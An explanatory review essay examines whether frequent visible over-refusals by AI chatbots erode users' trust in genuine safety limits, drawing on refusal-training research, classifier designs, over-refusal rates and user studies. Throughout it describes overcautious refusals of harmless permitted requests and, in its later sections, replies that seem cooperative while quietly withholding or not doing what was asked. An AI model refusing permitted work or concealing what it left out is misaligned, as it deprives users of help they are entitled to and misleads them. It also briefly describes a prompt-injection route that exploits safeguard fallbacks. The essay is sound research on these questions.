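# Whether frequent visible over-refusals erode user trust in genuine AI safety restrictions

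## What the claim says and the steps it depends on

Developers train AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse requests that could lead to serious harm, but the systems also refuse some harmless ones. An over-refusal is a refusal of a request that is harmless and within the system's rules. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to refuse harmful requests, then gave it harmless requests like one asking how to "access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents from an office legally and securely". The model refused them all.

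When an AI system refuses harmless requests, it wastes users' time. A common argument holds that people who often see these over-refusals also stop trusting the genuine restrictions, which guard against serious harm such as help with biological weapons. Justice Potter Stewart applied the same reasoning to government secrets in 1971. The argument sounds plausible enough that people tend to assert it without evidence, and there are few direct measurements of the effect.

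The argument concerns visible refusals, meaning refusals or downgrades that the system announces to the user. Users can't complain about a hidden limit, which weakens or alters an answer without notice, until someone discovers it. Over-refusals and genuine restrictions can come from the same rule. A limit on weapons biology produces an over-refusal whenever it blocks a student's homework question, and the student sees the same notice as a would-be poisoner.

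### How a system refuses

A refusal can come from the model itself or from a separate filter around it, or it can take the form of handing the request to a weaker model.

The model learns to refuse in training. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and adjust the model until it reproduces the pairing. To keep the model useful they mix in harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. In the version that Xue and colleagues study, training minimises this quantity:

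L = α × (error on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (error on harmless requests paired with answers)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight training gives to refusing. A harmful request consists mostly of harmless words. A question about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents, for example, also contains an office, some documents and a polite "explain the steps", and training teaches the model to associate all of it with refusal. Xue and colleagues call these harmless parts "refusal triggers". They removed the harmful part from the training requests and gave the model what was left. Before safety training, an uncensored variant of Meta's Llama 3 refused 3.63% of these requests. After training with α at 1 it refused 100%, and with α at 0.2, where the harmless examples carried most of the weight, it still refused 71.37%. At that lower setting, it refused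 45.38% of loose paraphrases that dropped several details of the original. These are small models under deliberately heavy training, so the percentages do not carry over to commercial products, though the mechanism may well do so in a weaker form.

A model that refuses a request usually gives a reason. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given: none, lack of ability, company policy, or the wrongness of the request. Most of the models relied mainly on the last reason. Those prompts were harmful, but giving that reason for refusing a harmless question would amount to a false accusation.

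The separate filter is a safety classifier, an automated model that checks requests or answers and triggers a block when it classifies them as risky. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, relies on classifiers for its strongest model, which it releases as both Fable and Mythos, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards so that anyone may use it, and organisations doing legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1, describes how the cybersecurity filter works. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request, and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A trained language model then examines that traffic, and the results from both determine whether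 to block it.

After a block, the system can stop and notify the user, or it can use a fallback, which hands the flagged request to a less capable model. Fable mostly uses fallbacks. Cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Claude Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A fallback is gentler than a flat no, but hadad (2026) points out in *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* that it can expose users to attack. Hostile instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads can contain enough hacking content to trip the safeguard, which then moves the user to a model more vulnerable to the attack. hadad would prefer a plain block with a notice, or an ordinary refusal message.

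### Why safeguards catch harmless requests

Wording explains part of the over-refusal problem, as the filing cabinet example shows. A filter also has very little information about the user, so it has to rely on what requests of that kind are usually for. For example, Fable 5.1 will look for security flaws in source code but not in compiled binaries, the finished program files that attackers typically have and defenders typically do not need. Anthropic concedes that some people have innocent reasons to examine binaries, but it blocks their requests anyway.

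Strictly speaking, a block of that kind is not an over-refusal, because the request, though harmless, was outside the rules. Anthropic doesn't count it as a false positive either, because it reserves that term for uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". More commonly, the term covers any harmless request that a safeguard flags as dangerous. The distinction matters for interpreting company statistics, but probably matters much less to the person with the binary, who knows only that a harmless request was refused.

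Developers also add a safety margin on purpose. Anthropic's June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, described safeguards "tuned conservatively" that would sometimes catch harmless requests. Anthropic widened the margin on cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because the model had become more capable in that field. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company says it accepts wrongly blocking many biologists because misuse could be catastrophic.

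When attacks are rare, even a very good classifier can block far more harmless requests than attacks. Suppose that one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and that the classifier catches 99% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of everything else. Out of a million requests, it stops 99 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests, so roughly 99% of its blocks are mistakes. A user would be right to conclude that these blocks are nearly always wrong, but that is not an argument against having the limit.

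### How often it happens

Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model safe requests and counting how many it declines. XSTest, from 2023, uses questions that contain alarming words but are innocent, such as how to kill a stuck computer process. OR-Bench followed in 2025 with a much larger collection, including a subset of especially hard cases. Both are still used to test small open models. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added eleven defences against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its rules) to six such models. One defence, Self-Defend, cut the share of unsafe prompts that Google's Gemma 2 accepted from 11.06% to zero, but it also pushed outright refusals of XSTest's safe questions above 50%. Across the study, safe questions with sensitive wording were refused more often than ordinary user queries, so a high refusal rate on XSTest overstates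 how often most people would be refused in daily use.

Commercial models now do far better than that. In September 2026 Anthropic published refusal rates for harmless requests that touch on sensitive subjects, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. It tested the models through the API (the interface for software developers) with no added instructions, and again on its consumer site with the site's standing instructions.

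| Model | API, no added instructions | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The standing instructions raised Fable 5.1's rate of harmless responses on a matching set of harmful requests from 94.67% to 99.53%, but over-refusals also rose from none to about one in 300. A low average over-refusal rate can also hide higher rates in particular areas. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refuses more often there.

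The larger problem with these figures is that Anthropic ran the tests without the classifiers it uses in production, so they include the model's own refusals but not those caused by the classifiers. Anthropic likewise reported "very low rates of over-refusal" for Fable 5 while users were complaining about its biology filters, and the report and the complaints could both be accurate.

There is less data on the live filters. At the June launch, Anthropic said they were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. In early testing of Fable 5.2 in November, the company recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security, with cybersecurity blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. These figures include both correct and mistaken blocks, so none of them is an over-refusal rate. An unsigned web study, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*,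 tried to isolate the mistakes by giving Fable 5 harmless exam questions and counting the blocks. It includes a warning that Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time, which would make the rates out of date.

An average over all sessions also hides differences between users, because blocks are frequent for only a minority of them. Fable's classifiers stop most biology research tasks, so a biologist may run into blocks every working day, while a novelist may never see one.

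### The five steps

For over-refusals to wear down trust in genuine restrictions, five things have to happen in turn:

1. A person meets an over-refusal, or hears of one.
2. The person judges the refusal to be mistaken.
3. The person's opinion of the system drops.
4. The lower opinion extends to limits that are justified.
5. The person acts on it.

People clearly encounter over-refusals and hear about them. Within days of Fable 5's release, Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* noted that examples of the cybersecurity and biology filters firing were "already proliferating online". These examples are presumably a skewed sample, since people are more likely to post absurd blocks than correct ones. Someone who knows the filters only from screenshots could easily think they are worse than they are.

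Users know their own purposes, which the system does not, but they may not know which details would help someone else build a weapon. Some will therefore mistake correct refusals for over-refusals. To the extent that this happens, correct refusals damage trust just as over-refusals do, and reducing over-refusals would only partly repair it.

When users' opinion drops, they may think the system is clumsy, the company is timid or the whole product is preachy. Li and colleagues suggest that the reason a model gives for refusing may affect whether people change what they ask for, distrust the model or just rephrase. They studied the wording of refusals and did not test how users react to it.

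The argument depends mostly on users' lower opinion extending to justified limits. This is spillover, in which disrespect for one rule that people judge pointless spreads to other rules from the same authority. Spillover is not automatic. Someone whose spam filter blocks a friend's email usually decides that the filter is bad, not that spam is fine. Similarly, a biologist could conclude that Fable's classifier is very bad at telling a vaccine from a weapon and think no less of the ban on weapons. But a user who cannot see why any particular block fired has little to judge it by except the system's record. If that record is mostly mistakes, it is not unreasonable to infer that the remaining blocks are mistakes too.

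The person must then act on the changed belief, and few will do so by seeking what the genuine restrictions block, because hardly anyone ever wants it. People can still act on the belief in other ways, such as sharing methods for getting round the filters or opposing rules that require them. Behaviour can also change without a change in belief. A user who learns to reword innocent questions until they pass has practised evasion, perhaps without ever forming a view about the restrictions.

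### What trust in the limits could mean

Trust in an AI system's limits combines three attitudes. A person believes that what the system refuses is dangerous and worth refusing, respects the limit by not looking for a way around it, and supports it as a voter or customer who wants companies to keep such limits in place.

A user can easily hold one of these attitudes without the others. A virologist may be quite sure that some protocols are dangerous and want every AI company to restrict them, yet still spend an afternoon rephrasing her own question to get past the classifier. Another user may think the danger is exaggerated but never try to evade the restriction, because he has no use for what it blocks. Each attitude also needs its own measure: a rating of how dangerous the refused request is, a record of attempts to get around the block, and a question about which rules people want. A study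 that finds a decline in one of them does not show that the others have declined.

Annoyance reflects how satisfied a user is with a particular response. It isn't evidence of any of the three, because people can be thoroughly dissatisfied with a rule they endorse. For example, a traveller who misses a flight because of a security queue may still support airport screening.

Users leaving for another product is also weak evidence that they have lost trust in genuine safety restrictions. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* covers complaints from people who were using AI coding tools to reverse-engineer devices they owned, including one who said OpenAI had banned his account over work on Samsung televisions. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, called the blocks largely accidental and said the company was fixing them. Matt Brown, a security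 consultant, said overly cautious safeguards were pushing him to invest in his own hardware and in alternative models. He used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank. Brown switched because the commercial tools got in the way of his work, and in these remarks he doesn't say whether limits against real attacks are worth having. His switch may still matter for safety, since a model running on his own machine has no provider's classifier in front of it, but that would be true even if he thought every limit was justified.

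## How people react to a single refusal

Most studies of how people react to refusals look at one response at a time. A participant reads a prompt and the system's reply, then rates the reply or picks the better of two. This is a good way to find out which refusals annoy people most, but it gives much weaker evidence about trust in safety restrictions, because nearly all the questions participants answer are about the reply itself.

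*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies, one on requests the model was technically unable to fulfil and one on requests that policy ruled out. The studies compared four styles of denial: brief with no reason, factual, opinionated and diverting. Participants found the brief denial significantly more frustrating than the others, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

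### One harmless question, five responses

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four refusal strategies with a full answer. Three of the strategies came from that earlier work. The fourth, partial compliance, gives general information but withholds the details that someone could act on. One test question was "What are some interesting experiments with household chemicals?" Suppose a science teacher asks it while planning a middle-school lesson. The replies below are invented to show the differences.

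| Strategy | What the teacher might read |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | I can't help with that. |
| Explanation-based refusal | I can't help with that, because some household chemicals give off toxic gas when people mix them. |
| Redirection | I can't suggest experiments, but I can explain the hazard labels on cleaning products. |
| Partial compliance | Household substances can show many kinds of chemical change, such as bubbling or a shift in colour. The result depends on the materials and the amounts. |
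| Full compliance | Put vinegar in a bottle and baking soda in a balloon. Stretch the balloon over the neck and tip the powder in, and the gas will inflate it. |

The first three are visible refusals. Partial compliance, as Zheng and colleagues define it, is deliberately vague and never mentions that anything is missing. The teacher gets nothing she can use in class and can't tell that a safeguard is the reason, so she may conclude that the system is bad at chemistry. In this form partial compliance is a hidden limit, which makes its good ratings harder to interpret.

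### How people rated them

Zheng and colleagues recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each participant dealt with four chatbots, covering dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. For each chatbot, the participant read two ready-made questions and was asked to adopt a harmless motive for one and a malicious motive for the other. For the chemistry question, the harmless motive was the teacher's and the malicious one was to create dangerous reactions at home. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote all the replies in advance.

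One group of participants received full answers when the motive was harmless and refusals when it was malicious. The other group received the reverse, so every refusal they saw was an over-refusal. Each participant saw four full answers and four refusals, one of each type, and rated each reply on scales from 1 to 7 immediately after reading it. This produced 3,840 ratings in all.

The paper reports the average rating for full compliance and the gap between that and each other strategy. Adding the two gives these averages:

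| Strategy | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Willingness to use again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 5.49 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 4.28 | 3.41 |
| Explanation-based refusal | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 3.30 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.59 | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 3.24 | 4.57 |
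| Direct refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 2.51 | 5.15 |

A direct refusal lowered satisfaction by almost three and a half points on a scale with a range of only six points. Partial compliance lowered scores by less than half as much as direct refusal on every measure. Redirection did no better overall than an explanation, which is a little surprising given how well Wester and colleagues' participants responded to the diverting style.

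On transparency, participants gave partial compliance 4.41 for how open it seemed about what it disclosed. This was slightly higher than their rating for refusals that openly said no and explained why, even though partial compliance is the only strategy designed to conceal that it is withholding something. Participants could only rate the transparency they perceived, so they may have scored it highly just because they did not notice the omission.

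The questions probably lowered the ratings for refusals. Zheng and colleagues deliberately chose neutrally worded questions, such as "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?" and "How do vaccines work?", which hardly anyone would expect a chatbot to refuse. These suit a study of over-refusal, but refusing a more borderline question might provoke a milder reaction, and none of the questions came near a genuinely restricted topic such as weapons biology. The participants were also acting out assigned motives, and someone who is refused an answer they never wanted loses very little. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check whether people kept to those motives.

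### Whether the motive mattered

Zheng and colleagues report that the user's motive had a negligible effect, explaining essentially none of the variation in satisfaction, 0.1% of the variation in ethical appropriateness and 2.3% in helpfulness. How well the reply matched the participant's expectations explained 73% of the variation in satisfaction, but asking people whether they got the information they expected is similar to asking whether they are satisfied.

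The motive had a near-zero effect on average because it had opposite effects on satisfaction with full answers and with refusals, and these largely cancel out. The average is therefore weak evidence against the claim that over-refusals in particular erode trust. Adding up the terms in the paper's more detailed regression (a statistical model that estimates how each factor shifts the ratings) gives the separate effects. When the motive was malicious, participants were 0.33 points less satisfied with a full answer and 0.66 points more satisfied with a direct refusal.

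The difference was larger for ethical appropriateness. Participants rated a direct refusal 1.08 points less appropriate when the motive was harmless than when it was malicious. The gap was 0.64 points for a refusal with an explanation and 0.30 for redirection. They rated partial compliance 0.21 points more appropriate when the motive was harmless.

Zheng and colleagues interpret the same regression differently, concluding that people with a malicious motive reacted more negatively to refusals than people with a harmless one. They base this on the terms for each combination of strategy and motive, but those terms can't be interpreted by themselves. The regression also includes a term for whether the refusal was deserved, which the motive and the reply completely determine in this design. There is therefore no unique way to divide the effect among the terms, and only their sums are meaningful.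 The sums suggest that people do mark down a blunt refusal more when it is a mistake. This result calls for some caution because it compares two groups of people, neither of which saw both kinds of refusal, and because the study told participants the motive. It is still the best evidence in the study that people distinguish over-refusals from correct refusals.

### What votes on real questions show

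In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) avoided the problem of role-play by using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask their own question, see answers from two models and choose the better one or declare a tie. He labelled 3,500 responses by hand, trained a classifier on the labels (88% accuracy) and applied it to 49,938 comparisons that each involved a single question.

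His classifier separates ethical refusals, where the model cites safety, law or propriety, from technical refusals, where it lacks the ability or the information.

| Response | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | n/a |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Pasch estimates that an ethical refusal lowers a model's chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal lowers it by about 21, after adjusting for which models were competing, the length of each reply and how closely it followed the question. He takes this to mean that users find ethical refusals less justified than technical ones, and perhaps patronising.

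That may be right, but the two kinds of refusal respond to different kinds of question. One of Pasch's examples of a technical refusal is a model without live data declining to give the current price of gold. If the rival model has no live data either, its confident answer is out of date or made up, and a sensible voter may well prefer the refusal. When a model refuses on ethical grounds, the rival has often given the voter what they asked for. Some of the gap between 4% and 13% could therefore reflect the quality of the competing answer rather than resentment at being judged. The adjustments don't account for this, because they cover the models and the replies but not the subject of the question.

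Voters were somewhat more forgiving when the request was dangerous. Pasch ran the questions that had drawn ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flags content such as violence, hate and illegal activity. Refusals won 11% of comparisons on flagged questions and 7% on the rest. On questions flagged as illicit, they won 15%, lost 34% and tied the rest. This is modest evidence that people treat justified refusals differently from unjustified ones, and it agrees with the sums from Zheng and colleagues' regression.

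A moderation filter did not flag 70% of the questions that drew ethical refusals. Many of these unflagged questions were about things like light-hearted jokes or cheating in video games. Pasch calls these refusals potentially overcautious. Some may have been justified, since a moderation filter can miss a harmful request, but a large share were probably over-refusals.

Wording also mattered. Among ethical refusals, those one standard deviation longer had a 9-percentage-point higher chance of winning, and those one standard deviation more similar to the question had a 1.6-point higher chance. When a model added an ethical warning but still attempted the task, it won 27% of its contests against ordinary answers, a much higher rate than when it refused.

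Chatbot Arena voters are a self-selected group and, as Pasch says, their votes do not record why they preferred a reply. Someone who votes for lock-picking instructions over a refusal might still think it reasonable for an AI company to refuse such questions.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from the same platform, by then called LMArena, to estimate how refusals affect the choice between models. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more, so weaker open-source models could compete for risky questions. In their model, forcing every company to refuse the same things could increase the market share of the proprietary models. Matt Brown's use of an open-weight model on his propane monitor fits this pattern, but neither his switch nor these results show what people think of the rule.

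### Why "I won't" can offend more than "I can't"

A refusal on safety grounds can imply something about the person asking, whereas a technical refusal only describes the system. A teacher who is told that a model has no data on household chemicals learns something about the model. If she is instead told that it will not help people make dangerous substances, the refusal implies that she might be one of those people.

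Linguists describe this with the concept of face, the image of oneself that a person claims in front of others. Li and colleagues base their classification of refusals on it. People want others to think well of them and to act without interference, and a refusal threatens both. Human speakers usually soften a refusal with apologies, hedges and explanations, often in ways that lower their own standing. Someone who says "I'm sorry, I'm hopeless with computers" looks a bit incompetent but spares the person who asked.

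The reason given for a refusal also implies who is at fault. A speaker who says they can't comply takes the blame themselves, one who cites a rule puts it on whoever made the rule, and one who objects on moral grounds puts it on the person who asked. This is why Li and colleagues count "my guidelines don't allow this" separately from "this would be wrong", even though the guidelines may exist for that same moral reason.

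The models in Li and colleagues' tests mostly cited the wrongness of the request. They made up for this mainly by offering safer alternatives and did much less to protect the user's feelings. None of the 77 refusals that the researchers used to validate their automated coding contained a hedge. In a close analysis of chatbot language, *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, Zappavigna (2025) found something similar. The refusals tended to open with an apology and then moralise, telling users what is "important" and "not appropriate".

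Neither paper tests whether users take offence, and the experimental evidence on that is mixed. Pasch's gap between ethical and technical refusals is consistent with people disliking being judged, but the other explanation above could also account for it. Zheng and colleagues' ratings point the other way. Their explanation-based refusals scored better than bare ones on every measure, including how personally bothered, hurt or distressed participants felt (3.08 against 3.46, where higher is worse). If the implied accusation were the main source of offence, a refusal that spelled out the danger should have hurt more than one that only said no. The accusation may have hurt a little, with the benefit of a reason more than making up for it, or it may have been unable to hurt because participants were asking somebody else's question.

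A block by a safety classifier often gives the user even less information than a curt refusal from the model. In about 2% of Li and colleagues' tests, a safety filter stopped the request and returned only an error, which they describe as a maximally bare refusal. Such an error contains no specific accusation, but it also lacks the explanation that made refusals more acceptable in the experiments. Systems that rely on classifiers for their most important limits may therefore be using one of the least liked forms of refusal where user acceptance matters most.

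### Refusals to people in distress

An implied rejection could matter more to someone who is using a chatbot for emotional support. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that a refusal can cause harm when a safety rule abruptly ends such a conversation. The user has disclosed something painful to a system that seemed warm and attentive, and it responds with a scripted referral to a crisis line. They compare this to a therapist who drops a client without warning. They suggest that it may cause shame or a sense of abandonment, and may discourage the person from seeking help later from people or AI.

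Ni and Yang describe their paper as a viewpoint that offers a conceptual framework rather than accumulated evidence, and their argument does not rest on data about how often refusals hurt users or how badly. Their main illustration is one anonymised post on RedNote, a Chinese social network, by a user who described "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted the conversation. They also cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users express explicit or implicit suicidal planning or intent. With 700 million weekly users, that is about a million people a week, so even a rare harm could affect many. The estimate covers people at risk and does not show how many of them a refusal has hurt.

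Ni and Yang propose replacing the abrupt stop with a gradual one. The system would explain its limits before a sensitive subject comes up. If a limit later applied, the system would acknowledge the person's feelings, explain the rule in ordinary language and offer a choice of next steps. One suggested line is "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you." This is roughly consistent with the theory of face, since it moves responsibility from the user to the system. Ni and Yang present this approach as a hypothesis for others to test. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) likewise treats refusals in mental health support as experiences that develop over a conversation, which an experiment with one question and one reply cannot capture.

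The connection to trust in safety limits is loose here. Many of these interventions are not over-refusals, because the person really is at risk. Ni and Yang object to how the AI refuses, not to the rule against encouraging self-harm.

### Giving part of the answer

If people mind a refusal less when they still get something useful, developers could train models to give partial help instead of refusing outright. This is the idea behind OpenAI's safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues described in 2025. Older safety training tended to teach models to either comply fully or refuse. A safe completion, as Li and colleagues summarise it, addresses the user's underlying need and leaves out the harmful details. For the chemistry teacher, it could include several safe demonstrations and a warning never to mix bleach with other cleaners, which would serve her better than any of the four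 refusals in the table.

The partial compliance that Zheng and colleagues tested is deliberately vague and doesn't disclose what it leaves out, whereas a safe completion can give any harmless details and identify what it omits. The study's ratings are therefore only indirect evidence about safe completions. People should like a more useful answer better, but disclosing the omission might reduce some of that goodwill, and the experiment didn't test answers that were both specific and open about what they left out.

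Training did not seem to favour partial compliance in tests by Zheng and colleagues. They gave the same kinds of question to nine models and found that partial compliance was less common than the other refusal strategies. They then tested six reward models, which score a model's answers during training. These often ranked partial compliance last, and several ranked a direct refusal first when the user's motive was malicious. A developer who trained on those scores would teach a model to refuse in the way people like least.

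Newer models show some sign of moving towards softer refusals, though not always in a helpful way. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) audited models by asking them to repeat Wikipedia passages on social issues. Newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 increasingly gave replies that seemed to cooperate but did not do what the user had asked. Users may take longer to recognise such a reply as a refusal, and may be more annoyed when they do.

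The ratings create a dilemma for the argument about trust. The easiest way to make a refusal less irritating is to make it less noticeable. People who don't notice a refusal can't come to despise the limits because of it, but they can't learn from it that the limits are sensible either. The teacher is also left with a poor answer that she has no reason to question.

### Belief in other limits

None of these measurements shows whether an over-refusal changes what people think of a restriction it did not involve. Most of Zheng and colleagues' questions concern the reply on the screen. The rating for ethical appropriateness comes closest to an opinion about a restriction, but it covers only the refusal the participant has just read. Willingness to use the chatbot again, which fell from 5.49 after a full answer to 2.51 after a direct refusal, is a broader judgement but still an opinion about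 a product. Experiments that vary how often a system refuses can show more about opinions of the whole system, but to test for spillover, researchers have to ask about a different restriction. For example, after the chemistry refusal, they could ask the teacher whether AI systems should block instructions for making nerve agents, and compare her answer with that of a teacher whose request was answered.

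Zheng and colleagues came close to running such a test. At the end of the study, they asked all 480 participants which of the four content categories covered by the chatbots should be refused. They use the answers to describe how tolerance varies by category, but the answers could also be compared between the group that had seen only over-refusals and the group that had seen only refusals of malicious requests. If participants were randomly assigned to these groups, a difference would be direct evidence on spillover. This evidence would be limited because the session took about 15 minutes and the participants had no stake in the questions. Finding no difference would not rule out a slower effect in people who meet over-refusals at work every day.

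## What repeated refusals do to judgements of the whole system

A person can dislike a refusal and still think well of the system that gave it. Over-refusals erode trust only if they lower the person's opinion of the whole system, and the usual assumption is that they do this as they accumulate. In the most direct test, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied how often an AI system refused and then asked people what they thought of it. Participants strongly disliked the refusals, but on average they rated the refusing systems about as highly as one that never refused.

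### Two refusals or four

Nahar and colleagues recruited 599 people in the United States through Prolific in February 2026. Each person read 18 general-knowledge questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum, and rated an AI system's response to each. The researchers had prepared all the responses in advance but displayed them as though the system were typing them.

Some answers were correct and others were hallucinations, meaning false statements presented as fact. One group saw nine of each and no refusals. The other four groups saw two or four refusals, with the remaining answers split evenly between true and false. The refusals read "I'm unable to answer that question", and in two groups they included a short explanation that the system had not found enough relevant information or had found conflicting information.

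Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5. The last column below shows the mean of each group's averages, weighted by how many responses of each kind the group saw.

| Group | Correct answers | False answers | Refusals | All 18 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | n/a | 3.38 |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.13 |
| Two refusals, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.21 |
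| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 2.91 |
| Four refusals, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 2.98 |

People preferred a false answer to no answer, even though they rated false answers as less accurate than correct ones. They apparently valued a definite answer, even one they had some doubts about.

Giving a reason raised satisfaction with rare refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When refusals were frequent, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. Nahar and colleagues tested the difference between the two effects directly and estimated it at about half a point (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.81), so explanations do seem to have helped less when refusals were frequent. This may be because people who saw four explained refusals read each of the two reasons twice, and a repeated reason may start to sound like boilerplate. If so, a safety notice with the same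 wording every time would have the same problem.

### The overall rating hardly moved

After the last response, participants rated how well 12 adjectives, including "likable", "competent", "trustworthy" and "reliable", described the system. They also rated their intention to use it in future. Nahar and colleagues averaged the 13 answers into one overall evaluation, which did not differ significantly between the five groups (F(4,594) = 0.55, p = .698). The F value compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, and a value below 1 means the groups differed less than would be expected by chance alone.

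A study can also find no difference because it is too small to detect one. Here the refusing systems scored 0.09 points lower on average than the system that never refused, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 lower to 0.10 higher, so a small drop is still possible but a large one is unlikely. Over the same 18 responses, average satisfaction was almost half a point lower in the group with four unexplained refusals than in the group with none.

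The refusals also didn't make people doubt the system's other answers. Participants gave correct answers an average accuracy rating of 3.98 when the system never refused and between 3.86 and 3.92 when it did, and none of those differences was significant. If irritation at a refusal spread easily to everything else the system did, some sign of it should have appeared in these ratings. But participants didn't credit the system for caution either. Their ratings of accuracy and confidence show no sign that they thought a system willing to say "I'm unable to answer" must be surer of the answers it does give.

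The average hides a difference between people. Nahar and colleagues measured the need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite answers, by asking participants how well statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain" described them. People one standard deviation above the mean gave the never-refusing system 3.64 and the refusing systems 3.23 on average. People one standard deviation below the mean gave 3.06 and 3.30, a difference that could be due to chance. People with a high need for closure therefore rated refusing systems lower, but they did not rate a system with four refusals significantly lower than one with two, which counts somewhat against the idea that the damage accumulates.

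### Opinions about refusing

The study also includes an exploratory measure that is closer to measuring trust in the limits. At the end, participants rated how much they agreed with statements about AI systems in general, such as "I see it as a sign of failure when AI systems refuse to answer". The ratings for six such statements were averaged into a score from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning a more negative view of refusals.

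Among people who had seen refusals, those who received reasons scored 0.33 points lower than those who did not. A brief explanation from one system changed what people said about refusals by AI systems generally, which is a modest form of spillover. Frequency had a weaker effect. People who saw four refusals scored 0.13 points higher than those who saw two, which was not significant overall, but among people with a high need for closure the gap was a significant 0.38 points.

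This is the study's strongest evidence that over-refusals do harm, but it falls far short of showing that they undermine genuine restrictions. The six statements cover frustration, reliability and interrupted work, and none is about which requests AI systems should refuse.

### How much the null result counts for

The result counts against a simple version of the erosion claim, in which each unwelcome refusal slightly lowers people's opinion of the system. The system in the experiment refused four of 18 harmless questions, or 22%. Anthropic's published refusal rates for its models on harmless but sensitive requests were all under 2%, although those tests left out the classifiers. The questions had known answers, the unexplained refusals were as curt as possible, and satisfaction with them was close to the bottom of the scale. If annoyance readily turned into distrust, it would probably have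 done so under these conditions.

However, the refusals in the study were claims not to know the answer, which voters in Pasch's study minded less than ethical refusals. The experiment also had no safety restriction that participants could lose trust in, and Nahar and colleagues did not ask about restrictions elsewhere.

The study also excluded polarising topics such as politics and religion, so participants had no reason to suspect the system of taking sides. Participants asked questions someone else had written, and the median completion time was under 17 minutes, which poorly represents the experience of being blocked at work every day.

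Half of the comparison system's answers were false, and participants partly noticed. In the other groups, refusals replaced equal numbers of true and false answers, so a refusing system gave less useful information but also made fewer mistakes, and these two effects may have offset each other. A system that always answered correctly would have been a harder standard to match, and it is closer to what users imagine they would have received if a safety filter had not blocked the answer.

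Finally, trust was only one part of the overall evaluation, which averaged answers to 13 items. Averaging was reasonable because the answers were closely related across participants, but the average could miss a fall in trust if the other ratings held steady.

### Systems that withhold uncertain predictions

An earlier experiment on a simpler kind of system suggests the same thing. In *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023), people labelled 30 short phrases as describing either a laptop or a jacket, with help from software that suggested labels. Its suggestions were always correct for the 20 clear phrases. For the ten ambiguous ones, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand", one group got correct suggestions, another got wrong ones, and a third got none.

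| What the software did on ambiguous phrases | Participants' accuracy on those phrases | Competence (1 to 7) | Trustworthiness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested the correct label | 76% | 5.75 | 5.78 |
| Withheld a suggestion | 69% | 5.58 | 5.72 |
| Suggested the wrong label | 42% | 5.75 | 5.88 |

The software gave no help on a third of the phrases and lost no measurable credibility. Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that abstaining may improve decisions, since wrong suggestions did far more harm than correct ones did good.

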